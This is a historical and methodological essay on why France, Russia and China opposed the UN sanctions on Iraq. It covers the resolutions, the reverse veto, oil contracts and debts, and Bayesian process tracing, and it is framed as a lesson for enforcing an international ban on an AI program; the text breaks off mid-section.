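# Commercial interest or principle: why France, Russia and China opposed the Iraq sanctions, and what the answer implies for a coalition against an AI program

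## The sanctions on Iraq and how France, Russia and China opposed them

The United Nations sanctions on Iraq banned nearly all trade and financial dealings with the country. The UN Security Council imposed them on 6 August 1990, four days after Iraqi troops invaded Kuwait, and lifted most of them in May 2003, after an American-led invasion removed Saddam Hussein. Five of the Council's fifteen members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) hold permanent seats, and each of the five can veto a resolution. All five backed the sanctions at the start, but from about 1994 France, Russia and China tried to loosen or end them, while the United States and Britain tried to keep them.

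People still disagree about why France, Russia and China opposed the sanctions. Some attribute it to oil contracts and unpaid Iraqi debts. Others point to the harm the sanctions did to civilians, a general dislike of outsiders controlling a sovereign state, or distrust of American military plans. The answer also matters for AI policy, because if governments ever agree to forbid some kind of AI development, they will have to penalise whoever breaks the agreement, perhaps for years. Iraq is a well-documented case of the major powers starting such an effort together and then falling out over it.

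### Two bans with two ways out

The Security Council imposed the sanctions in August 1990 with Resolution 661, which told all states to stop trading with Iraq and occupied Kuwait and to cut off their funds. Thirteen members voted for it, including the Soviet Union, whose seat Russia later took over. Cuba and Yemen abstained. The resolution exempted medical supplies and food "in humanitarian circumstances", but the exemption had limited effect. Herring (2002), in *Between Iraq and a hard place*, a critique of the British case for sanctions, points out that Iraq imported most of its food and medicine and that the UN offered it no way to earn the money for them until August 1991.

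The embargo's stated aim in 1990 was to get Iraqi forces out of Kuwait and restore the Kuwaiti government. A US-led coalition achieved that by war in February 1991. The embargo could have ended then, but the UN Security Council gave it a new purpose. The Council's *Resolution 687* (1991), adopted on 3 April with only Cuba against and Ecuador and Yemen abstaining, set the terms of a formal ceasefire. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres and its nuclear weapons programme. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), created for the purpose, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would check that it did. Iraq also had to respect its border with Kuwait, compensate the victims of the invasion, return stolen property, help trace missing people and renounce terrorism.

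The Council then treated the two directions of trade separately, and much of the later quarrel comes from this.

Paragraph 21 dealt with sales to Iraq. Food was now exempt, and essential civilian goods could go in with approval. Every sixty days the Council would review the rest of the ban and decide whether to reduce or lift it in light of the Iraqi government's "policies and practices", including how far it had carried out "all relevant resolutions". This standard was loose because it set no list of tasks that would entitle Iraq to relief once completed.

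Paragraph 22 dealt with the ban on Iraqi exports, mostly oil, and set a much tighter standard for lifting it. The ban would "have no further force or effect" once the Council had approved a compensation programme and agreed that Iraq had completed the disarmament steps in paragraphs 8 to 13. The paragraph set no conditions about missing Kuwaitis, Baghdad's treatment of its own population or who governed Iraq. The related ban on payments would end at the same time, so Iraq could again sell its oil and keep the money. A separate arms embargo, in paragraph 24, would stay until the Council decided otherwise.

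By 1995 the permanent members read these paragraphs in incompatible ways. Sarah Graham-Brown described the two camps that March for MERIP, the Middle East Research and Information Project. Russia, France and China held that Iraq was coming close to meeting paragraph 22. The United States and Britain wanted every sanction to stay until Iraq had complied with "all relevant resolutions", which in effect applied the test for sales to Iraq to the oil ban as well. Some Council members counted among these Resolution 688, a 1991 text about Iraq's treatment of its own people. The French replied that Iraq had to comply only with resolutions passed under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers binding enforcement, and that 688 was not one of them. American officials doubted that the Iraqi government could survive if it really ended its repression.

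France, Russia and China had the stronger argument on the wording of paragraph 22. The paragraph refers only to compensation and the weapons steps, though Herring, more cautiously, writes that it had always been uncertain whether Iraq also had to comply with the other demands. The three countries' claim that Iraq was close to meeting even this narrower test was weaker. Both sides cited Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM. He reported from September 1994 that his monitoring system was in place and under test, but he doubted Iraq's account of its past chemical and biological work.

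### The reverse veto

Neither ban had an end date. A veto normally stops the Council from doing something new, but when sanctions run until the Council ends them, one permanent member can keep them going by vetoing the resolution that would end them, which is called the reverse veto. Paragraph 22 was not automatic, because it required "Council agreement" that Iraq had disarmed, and Washington or London could block that decision. Graham-Brown, in MERIP, takes her definition of the reverse veto from the lawyer Ian Johnstone, who added that each of the five permanent members judges the objectives as it defines them. Iraq therefore had to satisfy the resolution as the United States read it, not only as France did.

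If the Council had imposed the sanctions for one year at a time, the United States and Britain would have needed French, Russian and Chinese consent at every renewal, and any of the three could have ended the embargo by voting against it. Instead, the sanctions stayed in force until the Council voted to lift them, so the United States or Britain could keep them in place even if every other member wanted them lifted. The United States never had to cast a veto to do this, since everyone could see that it would block any proposal to lift them.

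The opponents' remaining options were to argue that Iraq had complied, resist new penalties, and bargain over how the existing rules worked in practice.

### The committee and the oil money

The 661 Committee, on which all fifteen Council members sat, largely controlled those rules. It decided which goods counted as humanitarian exceptions and dealt with reports of smuggling. Under the "no-objection" procedure in Resolution 687, a shipment of essential civilian supplies went ahead unless a member objected. One government could therefore block a contract, so the procedure, much like the reverse veto, favoured whoever wanted to refuse. Such a block became known as a hold.

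The 1990 exemptions allowed Iraq to import food, but it had little legal income to pay for it. The Oil-for-Food Programme grew out of this problem. In 1991 the Council offered to let Iraq sell limited amounts of oil under supervision, and Baghdad declined. In April 1995 the Council tried again with Resolution 986, which all fifteen members supported. Iraq at first rejected this offer too, calling it a violation of its sovereignty, and didn't sign an agreement to carry it out until May 1996. The first food arrived in March 1997.

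Under the programme, Iraq could sell up to $1 billion of oil every 90 days. Buyers paid into an escrow account that the UN controlled and Baghdad could not draw on. The UN reserved the money for medicine, food and other essential civilian supplies, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research group. A fixed share went to compensation for the invasion of Kuwait, and smaller sums paid for the inspectors and for running the programme. Iraq chose its oil buyers and its suppliers, and the 661 Committee then vetted the contracts for goods. The Council raised the limit on sales to about $5.3 billion every 180 days in February 1998 and removed it in December 1999.

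Unlike the sanctions, Oil-for-Food expired unless the Council renewed it, usually for 180 days at a time. France, Russia and China could therefore veto a renewal about twice a year, but none of them did. A veto was of little use to them because it would have stopped the relief and left the embargo in place.

### What a state could object to

"Opposing the sanctions" can mean at least three different things, and a government could easily hold one of these positions without the others.

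A government could oppose the sanctions themselves, arguing that the ban on oil exports or on civilian trade should end. It could oppose their terms, such as the wording of the conditions, the list of goods that needed approval, or the addition of new penalties. Or it could oppose the use of force to back them, and deny that a resolution about sanctions and inspections authorized bombing Iraq. A government might want the oil ban lifted but the arms embargo and inspectors kept, or accept the sanctions but refuse to treat them as grounds for war.

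In 1994 France, Russia and China mostly questioned whether the sanctions should continue at all. That October The Christian Science Monitor's *Big Powers Arm-Wrestle Over Iraqi Sanctions* described American and British negotiators opposing French, Russian and Chinese ones who wanted the restrictions lifted. China's deputy foreign minister had promised Iraq that his country would "do its utmost to end this unfair blockade", and a Russian minister had publicly campaigned for the same thing. But when Iraq moved troops toward Kuwait that month, all three countries voted for a resolution demanding that it pull them back. Russia then pressed Iraq to recognise Kuwait's border, which Iraq did in November. France restored low-level diplomatic relations with Iraq in January 1995.

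### October and November 1997

The clearest public split over terms came with Resolution 1134, on 23 October 1997. UNSCOM had just reported that Iraqi officials had refused access to sites, destroyed documents and interfered with a helicopter flight. Nine members, led by Britain and the United States, proposed a response, printed in the United Nations' *Security Council Expresses Firm Intention to Take Measures by April 1998* (1997). Under it, the Council would immediately start listing the officials responsible, ban them from travelling abroad if Iraq was still not complying by the following April, and put off the regular sanctions reviews until 26 April 1998.

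Ten members voted for this resolution and five abstained: China, France, Russia, Egypt and Kenya. A resolution needs nine votes, and an abstention by a permanent member does not count as a veto. China, France and Russia therefore let the resolution pass when any one of them could have vetoed it. Describing the episode as a quarrel among the great powers can obscure the fact that Egypt and Kenya abstained too.

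The verbatim record of the UN Security Council's *3826th Meeting* (1997) contains the three countries' explanations. All three began by insisting that Iraq had to comply. Russia's ambassador, Sergei Lavrov, said that isolated incidents did not justify immediate new sanctions, complained that the sponsors had refused to mention a favourable IAEA report, and called it legally faulty to list people for a penalty that the Council had not yet imposed. France's ambassador, Alain Dejammet, worried that readers might think the new sanctions were already in force. Liu Jieyi, for China, objected to using sanctions as a threat at all. The American ambassador, Bill Richardson, rejected the argument that Iraq had blocked only six inspections out of 670, comparing it to calling a man substantially law-abiding because he robbed a bank on only six of his 670 visits.

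Less than three weeks later, France, Russia and China all voted for the travel ban itself. On 29 October Iraq had set conditions on its cooperation with UNSCOM, and it had then barred the American inspectors from working. The Security Council responded on 12 November by unanimously passing Resolution 1137 (United Nations, 1997). It immediately imposed much the same penalty that the three had declined to threaten in October. Their objection to Iraq expelling inspectors by nationality was stronger than their reasons for abstaining.

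They did attach a condition about force. The Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, part of Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war, quotes Lavrov telling the Council that the resolution ruled out using UN authority "to justify any attempts to use force". China's ambassador again asked for respect for Iraq's sovereignty. Russia drew the distinction between terms and force in a single speech, supporting a new sanction but rejecting military action to back it.

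### The voting record

The November vote was typical. The Congressional Research Service's compilation *Iraq-Kuwait* (2003) lists 39 Council resolutions on Iraq from 1992 to 2002 and counts 32 as unanimous, including 30 of the 35 passed from 1994 onward. In September 1998, France, Russia and China even voted to suspend further sanctions reviews, the formal route to ending the sanctions they disliked, until Iraq let the inspectors resume work.

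| | France | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals and diplomacy | Argued that Iraq was close to meeting paragraph 22; in January 1999 proposed replacing the oil embargo with monitoring | Argued the same; pressed Iraq to recognise Kuwait's border in 1994 | Argued the same; mostly supported French and Russian efforts |
| Abstentions, 1994–2002 | 1134 (October 1997), 1284 (December 1999); took no part in the vote on 1280 (December 1999) | 1129 (September 1997), 1134, 1280, 1284, 1454 (December 2002) | 1134, 1280, 1284 |
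| Veto threats | March 2003, against authorising war | Mid-2001, against the American and British "smart sanctions" plan; March 2003, against authorising war | No public threat |
| Votes in favour, of 35 resolutions | 32 | 30 | 32 |

These totals make the Council look more united than it was. Many of the 35 resolutions merely renewed Oil-for-Food. More importantly, the totals leave out drafts that sponsors withdrew or softened because they expected opposition. The unanimous resolution of June 1997 only threatened penalties, but an earlier draft would have imposed them, according to an Egyptian speech that the Iraq Inquiry quotes. In 2001 Britain and the United States dropped their smart sanctions draft, which would have lifted restrictions on most civilian imports, when Russia threatened to veto it. Early in 2003, TIME's *No. Nyet. Non. Through The Years With The U.N. Veto* said that at least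 one country would probably veto a new American-backed resolution on Iraq. France and Russia said they would oppose it, and the sponsors never put it to a vote.

Still, the three governments vetoed none of the measures that tightened the sanctions after 1994, although they could have vetoed all of them. They could not lift the sanctions alone, but if they had been set on breaking them by any means, they would probably have used the veto. Their abstentions also cluster in two short periods, late 1997 and December 1999. The second ended with Resolution 1284, which set up a new inspection body and offered Iraq a suspension of sanctions. By then the inspectors had been out of Iraq for a year, since the American and British air strikes of December 1998.

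### Where the three differed

France, Russia and China acted almost as one on the use of force. In November 2002 all three voted for Security Council Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm, and then issued a joint statement that the text excluded any "automaticity" in the use of force. They were further apart on the sanctions themselves.

France's public objections were the narrowest. In October 1997 Dejammet accepted the Council's right to decide and spent most of his speech on wording, proportion and the value of a united Council. When he mentioned "sovereignty", he meant the Council's sovereignty in making its decisions, while Liu meant Iraq's.

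China's stated objection was the broadest of the three, since it applied to sanctions on any country, and also the oldest. In October 1992, when France and Russia were still voting with the United States, China alone abstained on a resolution that transferred Iraqi oil money held abroad to a UN account. But China was the least inclined to lead, and it left the proposals and threats to France and Russia.

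Of the three, Russia opposed the sanctions most strongly in practice. It abstained most often, on small matters as well as large ones. In September 1997 it was the only member not to support Resolution 1129, which merely gave Iraq 120 days instead of 90 to sell its first $1 billion of oil under the current phase and shortened the next period to match (United Nations, 1997). It alone threatened a veto over the terms of the sanctions. On 30 December 2002, seven weeks after voting for Resolution 1441, it abstained with Syria on an adjustment to the list of goods that needed review, while France and China voted in favour.

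## Four explanations and how to tell them apart

Motives can't be inferred from the voting record alone, because different motives can lead to the same vote. A government that wanted its debts repaid and one horrified by conditions in Iraqi hospitals could both have abstained on Resolution 1284. An explanation is worth testing only if it is specific enough that the state's actions could contradict it.

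All four explanations have the form "the state opposed the sanctions because of X", so we need to define "because". *Hard Times for Soft Balancing* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2005) examines the theory that other powers use diplomacy and bodies such as the UN to restrain a United States too strong to confront militarily. It counts an action as soft balancing only if the state would not have taken it against a less powerful United States. The same test works for other motives. If France opposed the sanctions because of its oil contracts, then without those contracts, and with everything else unchanged, it would have opposed the sanctions less, later, or not at all.

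Whether a country was opposing the sanctions or the war also matters. Brooks and Wohlforth report that analysts do not consider economic incentives important to France's stand against the 2003 war, but this is weak evidence about why France wanted the oil ban lifted in 1995.

### Three commercial interests

The commercial explanation is that a state opposed the sanctions because of trade, expected contracts or debt. Abu-Gulal (2002) argues for it explicitly in *UN Economic Sanctions and Iraq*. He concedes that humanitarian concern also mattered to Russia, France and China, but gives the most weight to business pressure and Baghdad's skill in exploiting it.

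Abu-Gulal bases his account of the mechanism on the Netherlands, where he had represented companies that dealt with Iraq. Dutch firms watched French, German and Russian competitors win contracts under the Oil-for-Food Programme and pressed their own government to help. More than 90 of them registered for the programme. The economic ministries backed them, and the government came to support negotiations with Iraq while its foreign ministry supported the American line only in words. Abu-Gulal's work gave him inside knowledge, but it may also have led him to see commercial motives everywhere. By his own account, American oil companies complained about sanctions too, yet Washington kept defending the embargo, so business pressure can't have been enough by itself.

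"Trade, expected contracts or debt" also lumps together three interests that called for different policies.

**Old debt.** Brooks and Wohlforth put Iraq's debt to Russia at about $8 billion. Russia could hope to recover it only if the sanctions ended, because Baghdad could not draw on the UN escrow account. A creditor therefore wanted Iraq to regain control of its oil revenue, under a government that would honour Saddam Hussein's debts. In February 2003 The Christian Science Monitor's *Driving forces in war-wary nations* cited experts who thought a war could make Iraq's debts to France virtually uncollectible.

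**Current trade.** Firms that sold goods to Iraq or bought its oil under the Oil-for-Food Programme made their money within the sanctions system. They wanted a larger programme and fewer holds on contracts. They had no pressing reason to want the embargo lifted, and lifting it would have let in competitors that had stayed away.

**Some oil companies had deals that could pay off only after sanctions ended.** The Russian company Lukoil had a contract to develop an Iraqi oil field, worth some $12 billion according to Brooks and Wohlforth, but could not profit from it while the embargo lasted. Writing for MERIP in 1995, Roger Diwan and Fareed Mohamedi described agreements with the French companies Total and Elf that the parties could finalise within days of the sanctions ending. Abu-Gulal points out that the Oil-for-Food Programme did not help such companies, because they wanted the rights to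 produce oil, and under the programme the Iraqi government sold the oil itself.

A state that cared only about current trade should have voted happily for each Oil-for-Food renewal, while one that cared only about future oil fields should have found each renewal disappointing. A state that wanted only the oil fields also did not need Saddam Hussein in particular. Before the 2003 war, American officials offered to honour Iraq's contracts with Russian oil companies under a new government. That offer would have suited a state that cared only about the contracts, as long as it trusted Washington to win and to keep its word.

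Even a country's overall commercial interest could be unclear. Diwan and Mohamedi noted in MERIP that a rapid return of Iraqi oil would push down the price of oil, Russia's main export, and that Boris Yeltsin's government depended on American aid and investment. A Russian official weighing these facts in 1995 could reasonably have decided to keep the embargo. Commercial interest also explains support for sanctions. Saudi Arabia raised its oil output from 5 million barrels a day in 1989 to 8.2 million by 1991–92, partly to fill the gap left by Iraq, and stood to lose when Iraq returned to the market. The commercial explanation fits almost any vote by almost any country unless it specifies which interest was involved.

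### Suffering, sovereignty and force

The humanitarian explanation is that a state opposed the sanctions because they harmed Iraqi civilians. A state with this motive would not necessarily want the sanctions lifted. It should accept any arrangement that gets enough food, medicine and clean water to the population, even if the arrangement humiliates the Iraqi government or makes the state's own companies lose business.

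The sovereignty explanation is that a state opposed the sanctions because it rejects open-ended outside control of another state. Such a state could consistently vote for the original embargo, which defended Kuwait's sovereignty against an invader, and still resist the controls that outlasted the war.

The unilateral-force explanation is that a state opposed the sanctions because they served American military action or regime change that the Council had not authorised. In the narrow version, the state thinks a particular American plan is unlawful or foolish and would ease its opposition if Washington dropped the plan. In the broad version, the state wants to weaken American power as such and would look for the next occasion to do so. The German commentator Josef Joffe took the broad view of French, German and Russian policy in 2003, as did other supporters of the soft-balancing theory. Brooks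 and Wohlforth find no evidence for this view and complain that its supporters never considered the obvious alternatives of economic interest, regional security, policy disputes and domestic politics.

Two items on that list, regional security and domestic politics, fall outside the four explanations, so ruling out three explanations would not prove the fourth. Diwan and Mohamedi called a purely economic reading of French policy "simplistic". In their view, France feared that Iraq would break up to Iran's benefit, and believed that outsiders could monitor Saddam Hussein without economic sanctions. On domestic politics, The Christian Science Monitor cited a poll in which 77 percent of the French opposed war in early 2003.

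### Motives, justifications and truth

A government's motive for acting can differ from its public justification, though sometimes the two coincide. In 2001 the Russian foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, said openly that Russia had large economic interests in Iraq, and Abu-Gulal quotes a Russian oil executive from the same year: "What is wrong if Russian diplomacy benefits Russian business?" But ambassadors don't win votes in the Security Council by asking it to protect an oil contract, so their speeches appeal to concerns that other members share, such as law or human suffering. A lack of commercial arguments in the Council's records is therefore poor evidence that commerce didn't matter.

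Whether a government sincerely cared about an objection is a separate question from whether the objection was true or affected its vote. Suppose a French ambassador told the Security Council that the embargo was killing children. Medical surveys could show whether he was right, and his private papers might show whether he believed it. Neither would show whether France would have voted differently if Iraqi children had been healthy.

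People on both sides of the argument treat whether the sanctions harmed Iraqis and why governments opposed them as a single question. The hospital statistics could be accurate even if Total wanted an oil field, and children's deaths would not prove that France acted on their behalf.

### What each explanation predicts

All four explanations fit a state's opposition to the sanctions, so the details of that opposition are better evidence for telling them apart. *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case* (Wang 2026) makes this point in general terms, treating detailed features of an outcome as evidence about what caused it. For Iraq, the useful details include which relief plans a state rejected and what it asked for in exchange for its vote.

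| Motive | When opposition starts | Proposals the state accepts | If the stake disappears | In crises without that stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial: old debt | When repayment looks possible and the sanctions stand in the way | Plans that return oil revenue to Iraq or set some aside for creditors; a new government that promises to pay | Loses interest once Iraq pays or plainly never will | Goes along with sanctions on countries that owe it nothing |
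| Commercial: current trade | After trade under the Oil-for-Food Programme begins | A larger programme with fewer holds, even if the embargo continues | Stops helping Iraq when its firms lose their share | Goes along with sanctions where its firms do little trade |
| Commercial: contracts payable after sanctions | When Baghdad offers the contracts | Only plans that let foreign companies develop oil fields; a new government that guarantees the contracts | Drops its opposition if Baghdad cancels them for good | Goes along with sanctions where it expects no such contracts |
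| Humanitarian | When evidence of harm to civilians mounts | Any plan that relieves civilians, even if the UN keeps control of Iraq's revenue | Accepts the remaining sanctions once civilians recover | Objects wherever sanctions do similar harm |
| Sovereignty | When controls outlast the liberation of Kuwait without an end date | Sanctions with an expiry date and fixed conditions | Stops objecting once Iraq runs its own affairs | Objects to open-ended sanctions on any country |
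| Unilateral force | When Washington ties the sanctions to bombing or regime change | Strict sanctions and inspections, if the text rules out force without a new vote | Cooperates if Washington gives up unauthorised force | Objects to unauthorised force elsewhere, but accepts sanctions where nobody threatens it |

The table treats each motive as if it acted alone. Its last column is harder to use than it looks, because two crises never differ in only one respect. Comparing countries within the Iraq case is often cleaner, since France, Russia and China faced the same embargo with different stakes. In 2003 China had only one small oil field contract, according to the Monitor. If such contracts drove opposition to the sanctions, China should have resisted less than France and Russia did.

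### Why the evidence is hard to read

Trade figures are weak evidence for the commercial explanation because opposing the sanctions could itself bring trade. Baghdad gave companies from "friendly" countries priority for major contracts, as Abu-Gulal describes. A country that opposed the sanctions would therefore have ended up with more Iraqi trade even if trade had played no part in its decision, so a chart matching each country's contracts to its votes would look much the same either way.

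Dates help to some extent in telling the explanations apart. France, Russia and China were pressing for relief well before Oil-for-Food began, so trade under the programme cannot have started their opposition. The hope of trade could have, though, and the trade itself may have kept the opposition going. Dates are less help with the oil fields, because in 1995 MERIP was already describing Iraq's promises to Lukoil, Total and Elf alongside the diplomatic split. The influence could also have run both ways. A government might have sided with Iraq for its own reasons, received contracts as a reward, and then had something to lose by changing its position.

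A different problem arises when a state has several motives and each would have been enough. Suppose that Russia's unpaid loans would have turned it against the embargo, and that its distrust of American bombing would have done so too. Russia would then still have opposed the embargo if either motive had been absent, so the "would it have acted otherwise?" test wrongly implies that neither was a cause. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined. A sensible fix is to count a motive as a cause if it would have been enough alone, even if another would have been too.

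Mixed motives are normal. Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, calls mutually exclusive explanations "exceedingly rare", and the reporting on Iraq supports her. Jim Walsh, a Harvard security expert, told the Monitor in 2003 that he thought all the reluctant governments genuinely considered war a bad idea. The same article also covered their contracts and unpaid loans. Evidence that a government cared about money does not by itself show that it cared less about anything else.

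The people best placed to describe these motives also had reasons to slant their accounts. French diplomats would rather remember acting on principle, while American officials had reason to blame French greed because it made French objections easier to dismiss. Hostile or careless quotation can also distort motives. When President Jacques Chirac announced in March 2003 that France would veto a war resolution, the press widely reported his remark that "we want to live in a multipolar world", which sounds like a plan to reduce American power. Brooks and Wohlforth point out that in the rest of the sentence Chirac described a few large groups on harmonious terms, with the UN as their framework.

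### Weighing the evidence

Political scientists usually study a single case like this through process tracing. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, defines it as the systematic examination of "diagnostic evidence" in light of the investigator's questions and hypotheses. In practice, the investigator works out what evidence each explanation would have left behind, then looks for it.

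Collier sorts evidence into four tests. A "straw in the wind", such as high Franco-Iraqi trade, is only weak evidence for or against an explanation. An explanation must pass a "hoop" test to survive. If French officials first learned of an oil contract in 1996, for example, that contract didn't cause their 1994 policy. A "smoking gun" strongly confirms an explanation, but its absence only slightly weakens the explanation. An example would be an internal French memo ordering diplomats to block a relief plan because it would delay Total's contract. A "doubly decisive" test confirms one explanation and eliminates its rivals, though Collier warns that social science rarely achieves this. He also warns against treating the categories rigidly, since the same document can fall into different ones depending on what the investigator already knows.

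The likelihood ratio turns these categories into a scale. It is the probability of finding the evidence if one explanation is right, divided by the probability of finding it if a rival is right. To use invented numbers, a government with humanitarian motives would almost certainly give a speech about dying children, say with a probability of 95 percent, but a government with commercial motives would probably give it too, say with a probability of 85 percent. The ratio is about 1.1, so the speech is almost useless as evidence of motive, even if it is moving and accurate.

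Few such memos are written and fewer survive, so the chance of finding one might be only 20 percent even if the commercial explanation is right. If the humanitarian explanation is right, the chance might be 1 percent. Finding a memo would therefore favor the commercial explanation by 20 to 1, and an investigator who started with even odds would become about 95 percent sure of it. Finding none would have a probability of 80 percent under the commercial explanation and 99 percent under the humanitarian one, so the investigator's confidence in the commercial explanation would fall only from 50 percent to about 45.

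The numbers are the weak point. López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper (2026), in *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis*, imagine a researcher with twelve pieces of evidence about why a democracy collapsed, nine for her explanation and three against. She scores ordinary evidence at 5 to 1 and one secret memo at 50 to 1. If the pieces are independent, she can multiply the ratios:

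5⁸ × 50 × (1/5)³ = 156,250

That is near certainty. A colleague who reads the same documents but scores ordinary evidence at 1.5 to 1 and the memo at 2 to 1 gets odds of about 15 to 1, or a probability of 94 percent. Both favour the same explanation, but only the colleague has good reason to keep looking for evidence.

López and colleagues propose counting the pieces of evidence on each side instead of scoring their strength. For nine pieces against three, their formulas give odds between about 2.7 to 1 and 20.7 to 1, depending on how generously one treats the rival explanation. This is more disciplined, but simple counting would be badly misleading on Iraq. Forty speeches that repeat one instruction from Moscow amount to roughly one piece of evidence, and a count would favour whatever governments said most often in public. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for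 Process Tracing*, accept that nobody can fix such probabilities unambiguously, but they value assigning them partly because it shows exactly where two scholars disagree. For Iraq, that means a few decisions that one explanation makes likely and another makes unlikely are stronger evidence than a large number of statements.

### Two thought experiments

Suppose that in 1998 Baghdad had cancelled every contract with French, Russian and Chinese firms, shut them out of the Oil-for-Food Programme and repudiated its debts to all three countries. Suppose also that it had done so because of a quarrel inside the Iraqi government, unrelated to the three countries' votes, and that Iraqi civilians were no better off than before.

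Suppose Baghdad had cancelled Russia's contracts over a quarrel unrelated to Russia's votes on the sanctions. If commercial motives had driven Russia's opposition, it should then have faded, although perhaps not at once, since Russian firms might have lobbied for a while to win their contracts back. The other three motives would have remained. A government worried about Iraqi hospitals would still have had reason to worry, and the sanctions would have been just as open-ended and just as useful to American military planners. The quarrel has to be unrelated to the votes because if Baghdad had cancelled the contracts in response to Russia's drift toward Washington, further drift would not show whether the contracts had mattered.

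In another hypothetical, the contracts remain, but the Oil-for-Food Programme has worked so well that Iraqi nutrition, water and medical care have recovered completely. The UN still holds the oil money, foreign companies still can't develop the oil fields, and American aircraft still bomb Iraqi targets. A government with humanitarian motives should accept these sanctions, and one that profits from current trade should welcome them. But a government waiting to be repaid or to develop an oil field should still want them lifted, and so should one that objects to open-ended control or to American force.

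If a state kept up its opposition in both experiments, that would not prove it acted out of concern for sovereignty or dislike of American force. Either the contracts or the suffering might have been enough to sustain its opposition when the other was removed. To rule this out, one has to remove both at the same time.

If the state still objects after that, an expiry date would help to separate the two remaining motives. Suppose the Council agreed to end the sanctions after a year unless it voted to renew them, while American bombing continued. This would give a government most of what it wanted if it objected to open-ended control, but almost nothing if it objected to the bombing.

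## Contracts, debt and the oil trade

To show that France, Russia and China opposed the sanctions for money, it isn't enough to show that they traded with Iraq. The full argument has four premises:

1. France, Russia and China had a lot of money at stake in Iraq.
2. Iraq made that money depend on their position on sanctions.
3. Their governments knew this.
4. They opposed the sanctions because of it.

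The evidence gets weaker further down the list. Most of it comes from investigators who read Iraq's files and questioned its officials after the 2003 invasion. The Independent Inquiry Committee's *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005) is the last main report of a UN inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. The Iraq Survey Group's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) is part of the report by Charles Duelfer, who led the American-run search for Iraqi weapons.

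### The size of the stakes

Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil under the Oil-for-Food Programme. According to the Independent Inquiry Committee, Russian companies contracted for about $19.3 billion of it, or 30 percent, by far the largest share of any country. French companies bought about $4.4 billion, or 7 percent. The Chinese total is slightly higher than the French, at $4.9 billion, if it includes the London subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned firm.

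These figures are what buyers paid for the oil, and they earned far less from it. A Russian company had to pay roughly the market price into the UN escrow account, and often sold the oil straight on to a foreign trader. *Regime Strategic Intent* puts the profit of the Russian company Lukoil at nearly $10 million on more than 65 million barrels, or about 15 cents a barrel. On one contract in 2001, Lukoil made only three cents a barrel. Russian companies bought roughly a billion barrels, so a margin of 15 cents would have earned them about $150 million over six years. This estimate is crude, and it leaves out the goods that Russian firms sold to Iraq. But if Lukoil's margin was typical, the $19.3 billion figure is more than a hundred times what Russian companies earned from the oil.

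The purchases were also small next to each country's total trade. France and China each traded more than $400 billion of goods a year around 2000 and bought an average of $700 million to $800 million of Iraqi oil a year, at most about 0.2 percent of that total. Russia's purchases averaged about $3 billion a year, at most a few percent of its total trade of well over $100 billion, and much of the oil never went to Russia.

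Russia had more money tied up in old debt. In August 2000 Foreign Minister Igor Ivanov wrote to UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan that Iraq was unable to repay a debt to Russia of more than $7.8 billion, and that the sanctions had cost Russia over $22.7 billion. The debt figure is believable, since it is close to the $8 billion that Brooks and Wohlforth give. The loss figure is more doubtful. Ivanov put trade between the two countries in the late 1980s at $2 billion a year, so ten years of lost trade would come to about $20 billion. He therefore seems to have counted mostly lost sales, only part of which would have been profit.

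Even the debt was probably worth far less than $7.8 billion to Russia. Iraq had borrowed heavily from its Gulf neighbours as well as the Soviet Union during its war with Iran, and it owed India another $3 billion, according to MERIP. Lifting the sanctions would have put Russia in a long line of creditors. (After the 2003 war, Russia wrote off most of the debt.)

The largest prizes were the oil fields. In 1991 Iraq had exploited only 15 of the 73 fields it had discovered, and it promised foreign companies a share in developing the rest. Russian companies got most of the contracts:

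- Lukoil signed a contract in 1997 to develop part of the West Qurna field, which Baghdad cancelled in late 2002. In 1995, MERIP had reported that the whole field might produce up to 2 million barrels a day, as much as Kuwait produced at the time.
- Zarubezhneft, a state-owned company, and Tatneft received a contract in April 2001 to drill in three fields. *Regime Strategic Intent* values it at $11.1 billion.
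- Russian firms negotiated a ten-year exploration contract in 2002 but never signed it.

The dollar values reported for these deals aren't reliable. *Regime Strategic Intent* values Lukoil's contract at $4 billion, while Brooks and Wohlforth say $12 billion. The higher figure may include other projects, since the Russian energy minister also discussed a $12 billion deal in Baghdad in March 1997. Neither figure measures what the companies would have earned.

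Iraq had promised the French companies Total and Elf two giant fields, Majnoon and Nahr Umar. Together these could produce at least a million barrels a day, enough to almost double the companies' worldwide output. Fitz and Keliher (2003), in *New Master of Iraqi Oil Ceremonies*, report that the merged company, TotalFinaElf, had preliminary contracts for both fields as early as 1997.

China's deal was smaller, although accounts of it conflict. Fitz and Keliher write that the China National Petroleum Corporation signed an agreement in 1997 for North Rumailah, part of one of Iraq's largest fields. Most accounts instead name Ahdab, a much smaller field, which fits the Monitor's 2003 description of one small contract. As an oil importer, China also had an interest in Iraq. The US Department of Energy expected China's oil imports from the Persian Gulf to rise from 500,000 barrels a day in 1997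 to 5.5 million in 2020, so Beijing could expect to gain from plentiful Iraqi oil.

France, Russia and China therefore had large stakes, but mostly in debts and oil fields that could pay off only after the sanctions ended. A spokesman for Zarubezhneft said in the late 1990s that the company wanted its deals ready so that work could "start immediately" once the sanctions were lifted. The oil trade during the sanctions was worth much less, at least to the countries as a whole.

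But national totals can understate a commercial motive. Doubling Total's production would have transformed the company, whatever the effect on French trade statistics, and a few large companies with access to ministers can have more influence than their share of the economy suggests. In 1994 The Christian Science Monitor reported that many of Iraq's foreign suppliers were lobbying their governments to end the embargo.

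### How an oil allocation became money

The Oil-for-Food Programme let Iraq choose who bought its oil. Baghdad used this to give out allocations, which were rights to buy a stated quantity of oil at the official price set by the UN. Traders would usually pay slightly more than that price, so anyone with an allocation could sell it on at a profit.

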